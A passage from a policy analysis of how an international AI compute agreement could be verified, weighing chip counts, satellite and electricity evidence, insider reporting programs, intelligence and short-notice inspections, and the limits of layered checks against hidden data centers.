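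The limit on hidden computing is the clearest case. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for. They start from the 4.5 million chips, out of 20.2 million made, that public research has not traced to a particular company. Of these, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including some small companies that researchers can already name.

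A ceiling of one million chips is not reassuring, since that many chips as fast as H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Still, satellite searches don't provide any ceiling. But if a factory outside the agreement made 300,000 uncounted chips a year, the true ceiling after three years would be 1.9 million. The verifier would still calculate one million, and its images would not reveal the mistake.

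Epoch AI's estimate that its catalog covers 46 percent of global AI computing capacity would be wrong in the same way. If uncounted factories had made the world total a tenth larger than estimated, the true share would be 42 percent, and Epoch would have no way to detect the error.

| Facility estimate | What it takes from chip records | If nobody counts production |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing at known sites | The total number of chips made | The verifier can list the sites but can't say how much is missing |
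| Computing at a site of known power | The type of chip, its speed and its power use | The range becomes wider, especially for an unfamiliar chip |
| Largest possible hidden cluster | Chips made, minus chips traced | There is no ceiling |

A complete chip count can also reduce suspicion of a state. Suppose, as another invented example, that a count finds nothing missing 90 percent of the time when a state complies and 10 percent of the time when it has a hidden data center. A clean result then divides the odds of a violation by 9. If the state could have bought its chips from an uncounted factory, a clean result is almost as likely with a hidden data center as without one, so it is very weak evidence of compliance. A satellite search that finds nothing can't provide the missing reassurance, because such searches probably miss small sites. Losing this reassurance may be the most serious consequence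 of lacking complete chip records, since governments that stay in an agreement need regular reassurance much more often than proof of guilt.

Facility evidence could help correct the chip count, because it can also cover chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. If simpler chips eventually became good enough, secret factories would become possible, but they would still be easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

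Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a known factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. A satellite can measure the floor area without anyone's permission. This would set only a loose limit on the number of AI chips, because the factory might make phone processors or throw away many faulty chips. Still, a few chip factories are much easier to monitor than thousands of possible data centers, so satellites may be more useful for watching factories.

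### Which evidence survives which change

Chip-based checks could weaken if more countries make chips, if a dangerous model needs less compute, or if developers split training among many sites. Each of these changes would affect energy, facility and model evidence in a different way.

| Evidence | More chip producers | Less compute needed | Training divided among sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Weaker, because the total is uncertain | Weaker, because smaller errors matter | Little change |
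| Satellite images | Little change | Weaker, because smaller sites look ordinary | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Electricity records | Little change, and inefficient new chips may stand out more | Weaker, because more customers have similar loads | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Orders for power and cooling equipment | Little change | Weaker, because orders are smaller | Weaker, because orders are smaller and spread out |
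| Power meters at declared sites | Usable, but inspectors need new reference measurements | Weaker, because the unexplained energy allows a more capable model | Possibly weaker, because the training rhythm may fade |
| Tests of finished models | Little change | Weaker as a measure of compute, but still usable for limits on abilities | Little change |
| Training records | Harder to check on unfamiliar chips | Weaker, because a forbidden run is easier to leave out | Little change |
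| Insiders and intelligence | Little change, and factory staff may also talk | Weaker, because fewer people are involved | Often stronger, because every site needs staff |

Facility evidence therefore remains useful if new chip factories appear, because their chips need as much electricity and cooling as other chips. It helps little with the other two changes, which make each site smaller. Falling compute needs weaken every kind of evidence in the table except ability tests that don't try to measure compute.

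It also matters when an independent chip industry appears, because the verifier then loses the chip count. If dangerous models still need 100,000 chips at that point, the verifier can look for large buildings instead. If they need only 1,000, the buildings will already be too ordinary to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as compute needs fall, because it depends almost entirely on the size of a facility. Controls on new chips and monitoring at known sites depend less on size because they track individual chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that research should concentrate on finding hidden sites, though, because progress there may be harder than on the other two problems.

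### What insiders can add

People who work on a secret project know what it is for, regardless of who made the chips. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers on well-known models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who could also reveal a violation, such as those who build and maintain the data centers. A hidden site would also involve suppliers, finance and procurement staff, and the officials who ordered it.

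An ordinary hotline might not work against a government that watches its employees' computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits in person:

1. The state sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured.
2. Every visit lasts equally long, so the length doesn't identify an informant.
3. Employees read the official declarations about their own work on a supervised computer and can say privately whether anything is wrong. The verifier doesn't see the declarations.
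4. The verifier can offer rewards or asylum, and pays only for allegations that it can confirm independently.

The third step matters because an employee who doesn't know that a violation has occurred may still recognize a false statement about a project. The state could send impostors or leave people out, but anyone in the group could report that. Some companies in the supply chain have around 100,000 employees, so the program could cover only the most relevant ones. The program would work better for declared organizations, because a state is unlikely to send the staff of a site whose existence it denies. Suppliers and former colleagues might still know about such a site, though.

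An insider's report can raise the odds of a violation more than a chip shipment does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that insiders report 10 percent of violations and that one innocent site in 1,000 attracts a false report. A report then multiplies the odds by 100, from 1 to 25 to 4 to 1. But the absence of a report barely lowers the odds, because 90 percent of violations also go unreported. Informants therefore provide much less reassurance than a complete chip count.

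Interviews could expose people who would never volunteer information, because a group may struggle to tell the same lie consistently. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

The number of potential informants may also shrink as AI takes over research work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a simple forecast by the research organization METR that AI will be able to do over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. People would probably still run the organizations and maintain the data centers. Baker and colleagues mention that AI systems doing engineering work could be required to report violations. A state could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would then be potential informants.

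### Monitoring without the other side's consent

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, break into computers and recruit informants without an agreement. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of treaty violations from national intelligence agencies instead of discovering them itself. Countries with weaker agencies could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States.

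In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP responded with 23 recommendations, including that American intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing abroad. The agencies would find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing and how it is used, much as they track nuclear material to support the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigations.

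The proposal argues that technical checks at declared data centers are useful only if each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared ones. It also argues that governments may want a deal before those checks are ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the verification. It is realistic that the checks won't be ready in time, because by IFP's optimistic estimate barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

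Even this proposal uses chip records. The agencies would combine intercepted communications and human sources with satellite and infrared images, and keep records of the AI chip supply chain. IFP separately recommends that the US export-control agency track sales of American chips. Such records are less useful against a country that makes its own chips, a weakness that Wasil and colleagues also identify in customs data.

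Intelligence is also a weak basis for open discussion between governments because its sources are often secret, as Wasil and colleagues point out. An agency might be certain that a site is illegal but unable to show anyone else why. It could still use the intelligence to choose a site for inspectors to visit, and they could collect evidence that everyone can see.

### Inspections at short notice

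An inspection can settle most of the doubts that images and electricity records leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request short-notice challenge inspections when they suspect another member of violating it. The New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each.

With 18 inspections a year, the verifier in the example above would take about a year and a half to find one violating site if it had only an image and an overlapping load. It would take about a month if it also had evidence of the chip shipment, and 56 years if it visited buildings at random. Inspectors therefore still need other evidence, and the value of that evidence depends largely on how many visits the agreement allows.

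Agreements can also allow inspections of a wider area. Under the nuclear test ban, an inspection could cover up to 1,000 square kilometers. A similar right would help when the verifier knows the district but not the building. But it would expose many unrelated businesses and military sites, so states might refuse it.

Inspectors need the host's permission to enter, and Wasil and colleagues warn that waiting for it can give a violator time to hide evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation. That rule needs no chip data and would penalize obstruction even when the verifier's original suspicion was weak. But it would also penalize a state that refused entry to protect an unrelated military secret.

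### The case for layers, and where it is weakest

Baker and colleagues make the strongest case that several imperfect checks can be enough. To avoid detection, a violator has to defeat every check that applies to its project. The checks also fail for different reasons: security features in chips can have design flaws, power meters are imprecise, and employees may stay silent out of loyalty or fear.

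Getting around one check can expose the violator to another. Defeating a security feature takes specialists, and one expert interviewed for the paper estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers. Another said that many people at the factory would normally notice a secret change to a chip's design. A state that moves a data center underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one. Even a check that a state can evade may therefore force it to spend more and involve more people. For each of the six main layers, the researchers described a plausible defense against every method of evasion they identified, though much of the technology doesn't exist yet.

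Wasil and colleagues make a similar argument with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each slice covers the holes in the one before it. They pair each of their methods with others that make up for its limitations. Satellites may miss an underground site, for example, but its electricity use is difficult to hide and an intelligence agency might notice the construction. Inspectors can follow up an informant's report, and financial records can show whether the money went where the informant said.

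The argument is convincing for declared data centers, where inspectors can combine meter readings, interviews and re-run computations. The argument is weaker for hidden ones, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If a violator has a 95 percent chance of being caught at a declared site and a 40 percent chance at a hidden one, it will choose the hidden one.

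Three of the six layers rely on chip-based methods to rule out hidden sites. They either track chips from the factory or use chips and servers that refuse to run forbidden work, and an independent chip producer could avoid both. The remaining methods are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, supported by satellites and inspections. If each of those three had an independent 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 78 percent. But a state that kept the project to a small, closely watched group could defeat all three in the same way, and the combined chance might then be little better than 40 percent.

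The Swiss cheese model has the same problem. Wasil and colleagues list only customs data on imports of computing equipment to make up for the weaknesses of energy monitoring. For the weaknesses of customs data, they list inspections of chip factories and tracking of chip locations, so a verifier who followed these pairings would still end up checking chips.

Baker and colleagues don't expect any combination of checks to work forever. They think it will probably become impossible to prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or ability, and that verification should be used to oversee the most advanced AI while societies prepare defenses. If those preparations take too long, they suggest slowing the growth of AI computing with rules on who can make and acquire AI hardware. A government could enforce such rules only if it knew who was making the chips.
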